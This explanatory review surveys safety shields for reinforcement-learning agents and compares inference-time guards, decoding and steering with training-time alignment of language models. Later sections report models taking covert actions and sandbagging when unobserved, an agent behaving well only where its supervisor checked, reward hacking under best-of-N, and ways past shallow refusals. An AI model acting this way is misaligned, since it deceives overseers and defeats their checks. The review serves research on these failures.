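A shield can also interfere with learning the task. In the rover task, an agent might need to risk running out of energy to reach the goal quickly. When episodes lasted only about 13 steps, agents without a shield earned more reward because they broke the safety rule and took this risk, while the shield kept sending the others back to recharge. This result counts against the shield only if reward matters more than safety.

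The second difference is that the agents kept learning after the shield was switched off. Agents whose shield was suddenly switched off had no violations in their first 1,000 episodes, so all 1,867 came from the remaining 4,000. They therefore had violations in 47% of those later episodes, compared with about 10% in the final test after training. Some of this drop may be due to less random exploration in the final test, but it suggests that the agents were unsafe when the shield was switched off and learned to behave more safely afterwards.

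The two studies may therefore conflict less than they appear to. The Snake experiment measured only what agents had learned behind the shield, while Carr and colleagues' final count also included what agents learned after it was removed. To compare the studies directly, researchers would have to stop Carr and colleagues' agents from learning after 1,000 episodes and test them without a shield, or let the Snake agents keep learning without one.

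### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recently, Pranger and Könighofer compared PPO agents trained with and without a mask in a slippery grid world containing lava. The masked agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava, while the unmasked agents eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling in throughout training. This matches the faster and safer learning that Carr and colleagues saw, but it doesn't show how the masked agents would behave once the mask was removed.

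The closest recent counterpart to the Snake result comes from Gadipudi and colleagues. As a standard baseline, they trained robots using SAC with a filter in place. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes but still reached their goals every time, so measuring only goal completion would have missed the collisions.

The methods in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* and *Turning Safety into Competence* keep the filter on at deployment, so their good results don't show how the policies would behave without it.

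### Unlearned dangers and unfamiliar states

A policy can fail without its shield for two reasons. It may never have learned that an action is unsafe, even in a state it often visited in training. Or it may enter a state that the shield always kept it out of, so it never learned how to act there.

The delivery drone, for example, might fly towards a building because training never penalised it for proposing that move. Even if it proposed only safe moves in familiar cells, a gust of wind could carry it into an unfamiliar one beside the building, where it might choose an unsafe move.

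While the shield is still on, researchers can look for dangers the agent has not learned to avoid. In two-dimensional docking, agents trained behind the implicit simplex shield without a penalty triggered interventions in 28% of their steps, so they were still proposing unsafe actions in familiar situations. With a mask, researchers can instead check how much probability the policy would give to the forbidden actions without the mask.

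If a shield is cautious, the number of interventions can exaggerate how often the agent would act unsafely without it. In Hamilton and colleagues' study, agents trained without a shield but with a penalty for speeding exceeded the limit for about one step per attempt when they ran unshielded. When the researchers added the explicit projection filter, it intervened about 135 times per attempt. Most of the actions it changed would not have broken the limit.

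Bad choices in unfamiliar states are harder to find because the record of shielded runs doesn't include those states. Researchers can create such states in a simulator by placing the agent close to danger and letting it act without the shield. The published win counts for Snake don't separate performance lost to bad choices at familiar crossings from performance lost to tight positions that the shield had prevented. The two tests would show how much each contributed.

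An experiment by Gadipudi and colleagues more clearly separates the effect of how actions are recorded from the effect of situations missing from the training data. Training only on executed safe actions, with an algorithm that never estimates the value of untried actions, reduced collisions to 8% with three robots. With sixteen robots, the same policy led to a collision in every episode. The training data contained no such crowded near-collisions, so recording actions better could not prepare the robots for them.

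Adding a filter to a trained policy can also put the agent in states unfamiliar to the policy. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tested filters on robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations. A filter that pushed the robot away from a nearby person often left it in positions the policy could not recover from. A filter that slowed the robot but kept it on its intended path achieved a 51% higher task success rate.

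## Can training make the shield unnecessary?

Some training methods aim to produce a policy that is safe without its shield. The earlier ones focus on dangers the policy hasn't learned to avoid, rather than on unfamiliar states, and usually penalise the policy for proposing actions that the shield blocks.

### Learning from blocked proposals

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum, with a backup controller that could take over. They call an action unrecoverable if, one step later, the backup could no longer guarantee safety. In one version of the training, the backup replaced each unrecoverable action and the algorithm learned from the replacement. In the other, the algorithm learned from the network's own proposal, with a large penalty, and the backup then ended the attempt safely. The researchers tested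 the trained policies from 1,000 starting positions. With both an on-policy and an off-policy algorithm, the policies trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, and those trained on penalised proposals never did.

The architecture continues training the network after deployment. While the backup is in control, the network keeps proposing actions, and a simulator computes where each one would have led one step later. The algorithm trains the network on these simulated results, so the network can learn from mistakes that never take effect.

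Phan and colleagues tested this on a simulated rover crossing a field of 12 obstacles. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 trips, and the network received about 71,000 updates during those takeovers. When the researchers then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 starting points, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, down from 100 before this retraining, and reached its target in 970, up from 865. Three million extra steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations the rover met in use.

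The obstacles stood in the same places in training and testing, and eight failures in 1,000 would be too many for most vehicles. Phan and colleagues keep the backup on. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) give another reason to do so in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*. They used the architecture to regulate voltage in a small simulated power grid, and the backup kept the grid safe even when they attacked the neural network.

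Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed SAILR to train policies that will run without a shield. During training, a shield estimates how much riskier a proposed action is than the backup policy's choice and intervenes if the difference exceeds a threshold η. The backup then steers the system to safety, but the learner's record of the episode ends at the proposed action, with a reward of −1. The policy therefore can't gain reward by triggering the backup, as the policy in the earlier two-action example could.

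They prove a limit on the probability that the final policy fails without the shield. When η and σ are small, it is

P(failure) ≤ P_b + (η + σ)/(1 − γ) + ε,

where P_b is the estimated probability that the backup fails, σ is the error allowed in the risk estimates, and ε is the amount by which the policy's total reward falls short of the best possible in training. Later failures count for less because of the discount factor γ. If P_b is 1%, η + σ is 0.0001, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the limit is 3%.

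An ε of 0.01 is hard to achieve. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the total can reach 100, and a policy that falls one point short has no guarantee. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 would divide the last term by 100 but would also weaken the guarantee on task performance.

The guarantee also depends on the shield allowing at least one action in every state. If the shield blocks every action in some state, a policy can earn enough reward on the way there to make up for the penalty.

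A shield can prevent every safety violation in training and still produce a policy that is unsafe without it. In one experiment, a simulated two-legged runner earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. One shield checked only the height predicted after the next action. It allowed no violations in training, but the policy was consistently unsafe when the shield was removed. Wagener and colleagues think this shield probably left the runner without a permitted action in some states. Policies trained with a shield that planned several steps ahead were consistently safe without it.

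### Adding a safety reward

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) keeps the filter on during training and adds a safety reward with two parts. The first part subtracts the amount by which a proposed action breaks the filter's rule. The second falls from 0 towards −1 as the filter's correction gets larger, so it works like the correction penalties described earlier.

They tested the combination on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 1,000 random layouts.

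| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

As in Snake, the policy trained with only the filter did worse on its own than the policy trained with neither, probably also because the filter prevented the collisions that the ordinary reward would have penalised.

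Most of the improvement came from the safety reward. Adding the filter during training raised the success rate in tests without it by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the gap was 4.1 points (91.7% against 87.6%). The filter helped more clearly during training, where it prevented violations and sped up learning.

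Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in simulation and ran it without a filter. The safety rule used the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle or, for stairs, the distance between its moving foot and the front of the next step. The real robot slowed or changed direction when its commands would have taken it into an obstacle. It also climbed low steps outdoors and 30-centimetre steps indoors, and a policy trained without the safety changes stumbled on the indoor steps.

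These were demonstrations without success rates, so they show that the robot can do these things but not how reliably it does them. The stair training also changed the rewards for lifting the feet, which may account for some of the difference.

### Creating the missing dangerous states

A policy can learn from penalties about the unsafe actions it proposes in training, but it can't learn from them how to recover from states it never enters. Gadipudi and colleagues address both problems in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*.

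The filter's rule explains why the dangerous states are missing from the training data. For robots that set their speed directly, α is 3 per second and each time step lasts 0.05 seconds, so the distance to the buffer around an obstacle can shrink by at most 15% per step. A robot that starts one metre from the buffer can get no closer than about 20 centimetres in half a second, and it never enters. The data contain no examples of a robot getting back out of the buffer, although a small error by the unfiltered policy could put it there.

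The first part of their method uses an existing algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL), to train the policy only on executed actions. With SAC, action aliasing can lead the critic to overrate unsafe proposals. IQL avoids this by using only the critic's ratings of executed actions. It estimates a value V for each situation, leaning towards the better recorded outcomes, and compares it with the executed action's rating, Q. The policy then learns to imitate the executed actions, with weights proportional to e^(3(Q − V)). An action rated 1 above V counts about 20 times as much as one rated equal to V. Actions the filter corrected get extra weight.

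The second part distils the filter into the policy. At every update, the algorithm generates 256 states. In 40% of them, it places robots heading towards an obstacle, a wall or another robot less than 0.6 metres away. Another 30% come from the recorded data, and the remaining 30% are recorded states with random changes. In each state, a simple controller proposes a route towards the goal, the filter corrects it, and the policy learns to reproduce the corrected version. No robot moves during this process, so it can't cause a collision.

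In *SAFE-GIL*, Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024) collect dangerous examples in a riskier way. While an expert controller steers, they add disturbances that push the robot towards an obstacle and record how the expert responds. In a simulation with a wheeled robot, policies trained on these recordings collided in 19% of trials when the largest disturbance was a fifth of the robot's maximum turning rate, and in 7% when it was three fifths. Task costs rose by about 6%. Random noise did not make the policies safer, so the benefit came from choosing dangerous states, not just from more varied data. Stronger disturbances can push the robot into states from which even the expert can't recover.

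### From training loss to collision probability

Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022) proved in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* that a network that imitates a sufficiently cautious controller can keep part of the controller's safety guarantee. The system may leave the safe region, but only by a limited distance, which depends on how accurately the network imitates the controller and how closely the training examples cover the region's edge.

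Gadipudi and colleagues prove a similar result for a distilled filter. The full proof applies to robots that set their velocity directly.

First, the training loss limits the policy's error. The loss L is the average squared difference between the policy's action and the filter's, with both actions measured as fractions of the top speed u. For n robots, the root-mean-square error e in their joint action is at most u√(nL). With five robots, a top speed of 2 metres per second and a loss of 0.012, e is at most about 0.49 metres per second.

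Second, the error limits how far the policy can violate the filter's rule, ḣ + αh ≥ 0. Let ν be the size of the violation, or zero if the policy obeys the rule. In any state where the filter's own action obeys the rule, ν is at most the policy's error in that state for an obstacle, and at most √2 times that error for a pair of robots.

Third, the violation limits how far a robot can enter the buffer. After a time step Δt,

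hₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − αΔt)hₜ − Δt·νₜ.

If ν never exceeds some value ν̄, then h never falls below −ν̄/α, however long the robot runs. Errors do not accumulate because the rule becomes stricter inside the buffer. With α = 3, a robot 5 centimetres inside the buffer has to back out at 0.15 metres per second. A policy that always breaks the rule by 0.15 metres per second could therefore stop there but go no deeper. The buffer around an obstacle is 7.5 centimetres wide, so the robot would still be 2.5 centimetres from the obstacle.

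Fourth, the average violation limits the probability of a collision. If ρ is the width of the buffer, the probability of hitting a given obstacle at a given step is at most

C·E[ν²]/(αρ)²,

where E[ν²] is the average squared violation in the generated states. The constant C comes from the coverage assumption, which says that the unfiltered policy visits no set of states more than C times as often as the algorithm generates it. Suppose a kind of crowded crossing makes up 2% of the generated states but 20% of those the robots meet. C must then be at least 10, which makes the limit ten times as high. If the algorithm never generates such crossings, no value of C is large enough and the guarantee disappears.

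The limit is also loose. With C = 1 and the loss of 0.012 above, the limit on the collision probability is above 1, which is uninformative. Gadipudi and colleagues measured a much smaller violation in the generated states than the loss allows, about 0.05 metres per second. That figure gives a limit of 5% per step, which adds up to nearly 100% after one second. The actual policy collided in 0.7% of whole episodes.

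The proof is more useful for explaining what makes a policy safer. Across 21 policies for these robots, those with a lower loss generally collided less (rank correlation 0.86). In the audit, when the same policy controlled sixteen robots and coverage was poor, its violations during deployment rose to 0.17 metres per second, and 16.3% of episodes had a collision.

### Removing the filter

The main experiments used robots that control their acceleration, which is harder because a fast robot can't stop immediately. For these robots, the approximation error in the theory could use up most of the buffer, so Gadipudi and colleagues relied on tests. They trained policies with three robots and four obstacles, then tested them without the filter in the same setting and with sixteen robots and two obstacles. The table shows the share of episodes with a collision, followed by the share of robots that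 reached their goals.

| Training behind the filter | Three robots | Sixteen robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% / 100% | 100% / 99.7% |
| IQL | 8.0% / 99.9% | 100% / 99.9% |
| SAC and distillation | 0% / 95.4% | 13.0% / 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 0% / 93.2% | 2.0% / 92.6% |
| IQL and distillation (full method) | 0% / 93.4% | 7.0% / 99.6% |

In a team of sixteen robots, only distillation reduced collisions. Distillation alone was safer than the full method in the larger team, though fewer robots reached their goals. Each result comes from 300 episodes, so where no collisions were observed, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 1%.

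The results also depended on the balance between distillation and reward. With three robots, reducing the weight on distillation from 50 to 10 raised the share of goals reached from 93.4% to 97.9%, still without a collision, so a developer who tested only that task would have chosen the lower weight. With sixteen robots, the same change raised the collision rate from 7.0% to 36.0%.

Gadipudi and colleagues also compared their full method with their own version of CBF-RL, again without a filter and with robots that control their acceleration.

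| Task | Full method, collisions / goals | CBF-RL, collisions / goals |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, four obstacles | 0% / 100% | 2.7% / 99.0% |
| Three robots, two obstacles | 0% / 100% | 22.7% / 99.3% |
| Three robots, four obstacles | 0% / 93.4% | 44.0% / 11.4% |

The safety reward was still a large improvement over plain SAC on the hardest task. But it penalised robots for approaching any obstacle or each other, which they must do on every route through a crowded crossing. Even with the filter on, the CBF-RL robots reached at most 13% of their goals on this task, so removing the filter did not cause the low completion rate.

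The comparison is somewhat unfair to CBF-RL. Yang and colleagues designed it for single robots and trained it with PPO, while the version tested here used SAC and a reward weight chosen from three values in a single trial run. With one robot, the two methods performed almost equally well.

The full method's collision rate also depended on what the policy could observe. The policies in the results above sensed only nearby objects and had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across all the training tasks. Policies that received information about the whole scene, and used a simpler network, collided in 7% to 8% of episodes with three robots and four obstacles.

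In tests on real hardware without a filter, teams of three or five small drones completed 17 of 18 flights without contact. In the other flight, two drones touched in a narrow gap while following the policy's commands, which had directed them towards each other. A working filter might have prevented the contact.

### Conditions that language agents rarely meet

The robot methods require a correct shield that can be queried, a known class of dangerous states and a precise definition of harm. A language agent with a narrow job can come close to having all three. For the travel agent described earlier, the company's rules define a forbidden booking. Developers can invent requests in which an employee asks for business class without approval, and a program can check the agent's tool calls without making any bookings. Developers could use the program's answers to train the agent, then test the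 agent in a sandbox with the checker off.

For an open-ended agent that browses, writes messages and runs code, the shield is usually easy to query but not reliably correct, so a policy trained to imitate it can learn its mistakes. In the robot proof, the upper limit on the policy's violation rises by however much the filter's own action breaks the rule, even when the imitation is perfect. Zhang and colleagues, whose humanoid also relied on an imperfect filter, keep earlier unsafe and near-unsafe experiences in the filter's training data so that the filter does not forget them as the policy changes.

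Nobody has a complete list of dangerous states for such an agent either. A program can place a robot near a wall because it has the wall's location, but whether deleting a file is dangerous may depend on whether a backup exists or someone else needs the file, which the agent may not be able to see. Harm can also come from a series of tool calls that each look acceptable. Developers can generate many risky scenarios, but they can't show that these cover the situations the agent will meet, so they have no basis for estimating C.

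The definition of harm is the hardest condition to meet. A rule against deleting files without approval is precise, but one against misleading a customer leaves much to judgement. Language agents also lack an equivalent of h, a number that measures how close an action is to causing harm. The robot proof needs one because it assumes that a small difference from a safe action does little damage. But changing a few characters in a shell command can make it delete an entire project instead of a temporary folder.

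## Does aligning a language model at inference time change less than training it?

Developers can make a language model safer by changing its weights, or by leaving the weights alone and changing its outputs as it runs. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, call these training-time and inference-time alignment. Like any shield added after training, inference-time alignment leaves the model's disposition as it was. Training can change the disposition, but the size of the change has to be measured.

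### Methods for a frozen model

Xu and colleagues place a guard classifier, a separate model that checks text, in front of the main model. If a request looks clearly dangerous, the user receives a fixed refusal. Otherwise the guard writes a short risk report and adds it to the start of the request.

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks the answer while the model is writing it. In the main tests, the system holds back the latest 40 tokens, and a guard checks the text every 20 tokens. If the guard finds something unsafe, the system deletes the held-back tokens, returns the model to its earlier state and tries again, up to five times. In one version, the model writes a brief criticism of its own answer and continues from there.

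Guided decoding changes the probabilities from which the system draws the next token. One form runs a small safety-trained "expert" model alongside the main one. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, combine the two predictions as

p = p_base + α(p_expert − p_base).

If the main model gives the word "Sure" a probability of 30% and the expert gives it 2%, the combined probability is 4.8% with α = 0.9 and 27.2% with α = 0.1. Shen and colleagues use the higher α for requests that the main model rates as risky, and they apply the correction only when disagreement between the models builds up.

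In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N complete answers. A reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, then scores them and picks the highest-scoring one.

Activation steering acts inside the network. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a list of numbers called activations. Researchers find a direction w in these activations that separates, for example, toxic text from harmless text. As the model runs, they replace the activations x with x − αw, which makes toxic continuations less likely.

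### The target that both approaches share

Many methods of both kinds aim at the same trade-off. Let π_ref(y|x) be the base model's probability of giving answer y to request x, and let r(x, y) be the reward for that answer. Developers want a policy π that earns a high reward but stays close to the base model, because a policy that pursues the reward alone can drift into strange text that the reward model overrates. They therefore maximise

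E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart, and β sets how much this counts against the reward. The best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called exponential tilting. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove the formula by rewriting the objective for any policy π as β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

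Suppose a model has a 20% chance of giving a harmful answer to some request. A harmful answer has a reward of −3, a harmless one has a reward of 0, and β is 1. Tilting multiplies the 0.2 probability of harm by e⁻³, which gives about 0.01, and leaves the 0.8 probability of a harmless answer unchanged. Dividing by their total of 0.81 gives a 1.2% chance of harm. The chance doesn't fall to zero because removing the remaining harm would increase the KL divergence by more than it increased the expected reward. The objective, expected reward minus KL divergence, is −0.600 for the base model, −0.223 for a policy that is never harmful and −0.211 for the tilted one.

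An ideal guided decoder would draw its answers from π* without changing the model's weights, while ideal training would adjust the weights until the model produced π* by itself. Users would see the same answers from both systems, with harm in 1.2% of cases. If someone turned off the decoder, the first system's rate of harm would return to 20%, but the trained model doesn't rely on a decoder. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, derives its objective from the formula for π*.

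The rate of harmful answers still depends on the base model's disposition while the decoder is on. Tilting divides the odds of harm by about 20, whatever those odds were. A base model that gave harmful answers 80% of the time would give them 17% of the time after tilting with the same reward. Guided decoding therefore lacks the guarantee Baheri and Wei proved for their filter, that its limit on harm holds for any controller behind it.

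### Why real decoders miss the target

To choose one token at a time ideally, a decoder would need the score of every possible continuation, which no practical method can compute. In the example, suppose 40% of answers start with "Sure", half of those are harmful, and all other answers are harmless. The ideal decoder would start with "Sure" 26% of the time. A decoder that tilts by the average future reward, which is −1.5 for "Sure", would do so only 13% of the time and would lose many harmless answers.

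Chittepu and colleagues tested three token-level methods on a small Llama model. All three made its answers less helpful but also less harmful, according to separate models that scored helpfulness and harm. The strongest method trained a network to predict an answer's eventual reward from its first part. Another, which scored partial answers with a reward model trained on complete ones, did poorly.

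A decoder that intervenes everywhere can also worsen answers that were already fine. Hu and colleagues tested contrastive decoding, which subtracts the token scores of a deliberately unsafe model from those of the main one. At full strength, it cut harmful responses from 12.28% to 6.55%, but its answers were almost never judged better than a reference model's. When they applied it only after a guard had flagged a problem, harmful responses fell to 4.57%, and the answers were judged better about half the time. The self-criticism version did slightly better, with 4.53% harmful responses and a 56% win rate.

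Best-of-N avoids the problem of scoring fragments. A perfect scorer would pick a harmful answer only if every answer were harmful. If each answer has a 20% chance of being harmful, that happens 4% of the time with two answers and 0.8% with three. But real scorers misjudge some answers. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful in a way that the scorer mistakenly rates above everything else. Best-of-20 would then pick such an answer 18% of the time, so the system would behave far worse than the model would on its own. This is a form of reward hacking. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that well-tuned best-of-N is nevertheless optimal for winning pairwise comparisons, under mild conditions on the two models. Training on the same faulty scorer carries a similar risk, but the weights would then store the mistake.

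Selection is also limited to what the model writes. From each set of 20 answers, Chittepu and colleagues picked the one with the highest reward minus λ times a harm score, where lower harm scores are safer. When they selected for helpfulness alone, the average harm score was −3.50. Lowering it to −4 required λ = 0.6, and lowering it to −4.5 required λ = 17.4. They could not reach −5 because the model did not produce enough answers with low enough harm scores.

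### How many tokens deep does safety training go?

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that, in the models of that time, most of the change from training was in the first few tokens of an answer. The ideal comparison assumed that training changes the model's behaviour throughout the answer.

When given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had gone through safety training, began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, without this training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. Forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that figure to 2.1%. Safety training could therefore achieve nearly all of its visible effect by teaching the model a few opening words.

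The researchers then compared the trained and base models token by token along harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was large at the start and much smaller later. When they gave the trained models the opening of a harmful answer to continue, the rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer.

This test changes the model's situation but not its weights, so it measures disposition directly. Training had made the models refuse at the start of an answer, but had done much less to make them stop once a harmful answer had begun.

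Qi and colleagues' explanation resembles the problem of the robots whose filter kept them out of near-collisions. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalised for its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never gets to the middle of a harmful answer, so it isn't penalised there. Human-written examples don't fill the gap, because people rarely write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. Qi and colleagues used a similar remedy too, adding training examples that begin harmfully and turn into refusals. This extended the effect of training further into the answer.

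*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a second reason, which applies even when the training examples are complete refusals. After the words "I cannot", a base model already predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well, so it has little left to learn. In ordinary next-token training, the push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so a token at 5% gets a push of 0.95 and one at 99% gets 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that if p is above 1 − ε from some position onwards, the gradient of the model's predictions there is at most a constant times √(2ε). Real models are less certain than the theorem assumes. The researchers treat probabilities of around 0.5 as a weaker version of the same pattern, but at that level later tokens still get a substantial push of about 0.5.

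In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its KL divergence from the base model was about 1.8 at the first tokens and 0.5 at later ones. They first corrected this at inference time by lowering the score of every token that the base model favoured more than the trained model did. Given the first four tokens of a harmful answer, the model completed it in 47.5% of cases without the correction and 0.2% with it. Most scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by less than two points.

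The correction requires two models to run side by side, so Bach and colleagues then distilled it into the weights, as was done with the robots' filter. The model learned to imitate a teacher whose token scores were 1.2 times the safety-trained model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates whatever safety training had changed. A further penalty pushed down the tokens that the base model favoured. Across Llama and Qwen models, the success rate of attacks fell by 48% to 98%.

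How deeply training changes a model depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, the staged version suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly, with an average score across three models of 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

A model's activations may also contain information about harm that its output doesn't reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and read the model's activations there. Harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart the longer they went on. A model can therefore have shallow refusals and still represent harm at a deeper level. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts the evidence for shallow training in selected models, but not the conclusion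 that safety is merely a filter added at the end.

### Does training remove toxicity or route around it?

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how training affects the weights of GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. They first identified weight vectors that promote toxic words, then trained the model with DPO to prefer non-toxic text. On prompts chosen to provoke toxicity, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

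The toxic vectors had hardly changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Many tiny changes had together shifted the activations, so the prompts no longer triggered the toxic vectors. When the researchers strengthened the triggers for just seven of these vectors, the toxicity score returned to 0.458.

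Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, later showed that this account was incomplete. They copied the toxic neurons' activity after DPO into the pre-DPO versions of four models, which reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons in the same type of layer. About half of these neurons moved towards toxicity and half away from it, but the net effect was a reduction in toxicity.

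Both studies show that DPO left most of the old machinery in place, but it could still have changed the disposition. The trained GPT-2 wrote less toxic text with nothing added at inference time. Lee and colleagues brought the toxicity back by editing the weights, which produces a different policy, so their result is evidence about how easily someone could reverse the training. Qi and colleagues got harmful answers from an unedited trained policy in a new situation, which is evidence about what the training had failed to change.

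### Training against scheming

A model could also behave well only when it expects to be checked. In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before training and 0.4% afterwards.

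The models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised that their alignment was being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that this recognition reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they could not rule out that it caused part of the fall from 13% to 0.4%. If it did, the models' disposition in ordinary use may have improved by less than the measured fall. In the Simulation-Oversight experiment, evolution strategies similarly produced an agent that did the task properly only in the simulation where its supervisor checked.

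A model's ability to recognise a test matters less when the safeguard is an external block. A permission check stops any forbidden tool call it covers, whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

### Head-to-head results

Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of alignment on four models. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. "Editing" is their inference-time method, which imitates DPO by slightly shifting many neurons' activity. They reported three strengths for its main version, and the table shows the one that reduced toxicity least.

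| Model | Untreated | Steering | Editing | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.203 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.216 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.125 | 0.191 |

Simple steering left more toxicity than DPO in every model, while editing matched or beat DPO. Editing was somewhat worse than DPO at reproducing ordinary text. On Llama, it scored 0.196 for word overlap with real Wikipedia continuations, compared with 0.221 for DPO. The table shows scores with each method switched on. When steering or editing is switched off, each model returns to its untreated score, while the DPO models keep their DPO scores.

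Changing the weights gave slightly better results for broader safety training. Chittepu and colleagues compared best-of-20 with two training methods on the same small Llama model. Safe-RLHF, which trains with separate scores for helpfulness and harm, gave the best balance of the two. Best-of-20 came close to SafeDPO, a simpler training method, and was more helpful according to the scoring models.

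In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), the starting model was trained on example answers but not with DPO. Best-of-N raised its expected win rate from 62.9% with one answer to 73.5% with 64, close to that of a DPO model. The comparison was unfair on two of the benchmarks because the DPO model had already trained on data from them. The win rates also measure which answers a preference model rates higher, so they are weak evidence about rare harm.

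*Steer2Edit* (2026) turns steering directions into edits of selected weights. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the edited model scored 88.2% for safety and 28.0% for usefulness. The best competing steering method reached 87.5% for safety only at a setting where its usefulness fell to 16.0%. At a gentler setting, it scored 77.2% for safety and 30.2% for usefulness. The methods also changed different parts of the network, so the gap can't be attributed to weight editing alone.

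Steering does not always beat simpler inference-time methods either. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering methods with written instructions in the prompt. On both models tested, no steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also causing more side effects. Which method works better also depends on the goal. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), guided decoding helped more than training did on mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Training helped more where the reward was noisy, and combining the two worked better still.

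The choice of judge can change these rankings. Chittepu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised scoring models, so it seemed to be rating a single general quality. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) adjust the numbers that represent a prompt until a moderation classifier gives the answer a low score. They report that almost no flagged answers remain, but the same classifier does the flagging, so an answer that exploits a weakness in the classifier would count as a success.

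Qi and colleagues tested whether models would continue a harmful answer once it had begun, but none of these comparisons includes that test for the trained models. A fuller comparison would run the frozen model with its inference-time method on and off, and start both it and the trained model from ordinary prompts and from the middle of harmful answers. Two methods that score equally on ordinary prompts, with the inference-time method on, could differ widely under the other conditions.

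### What travels with the weights

External methods are easier to adjust and reverse than training because a developer can change α, or replace or remove a guard, without retraining the model. Developers can also use a guard with a model that is available only through another company's interface.

Steering a model can do damage even when people can inspect the change. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that vectors meant to change some other behaviour can overlap with the direction that controls refusal, so steering with them makes the model easier to misuse. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines how steering towards a narrow bad behaviour can produce bad behaviour more widely, an effect already known from fine-tuning. The damage ends when the steering stops, whereas damage from training lasts until someone retrains the model or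 restores an earlier version.

Training gains the advantage over a runtime guard when the model leaves its developer's control. Someone who downloads an open-weights model receives its trained refusals, however shallow, but not the guard that ran on the developer's servers. The same is true of an employee or intruder who runs the weights directly.

Developers can sometimes make the same change either at inference time or in the weights. Subtracting a fixed vector from a layer's activations has the same effect as adding a constant to that layer's weights, so developers can save a steering vector as part of the model. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tests steering stored in the weights and finds that later training can undo much of its effect on behaviour while leaving the edit itself almost unchanged.

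## What does further training do to a language model that was kept in check from outside?

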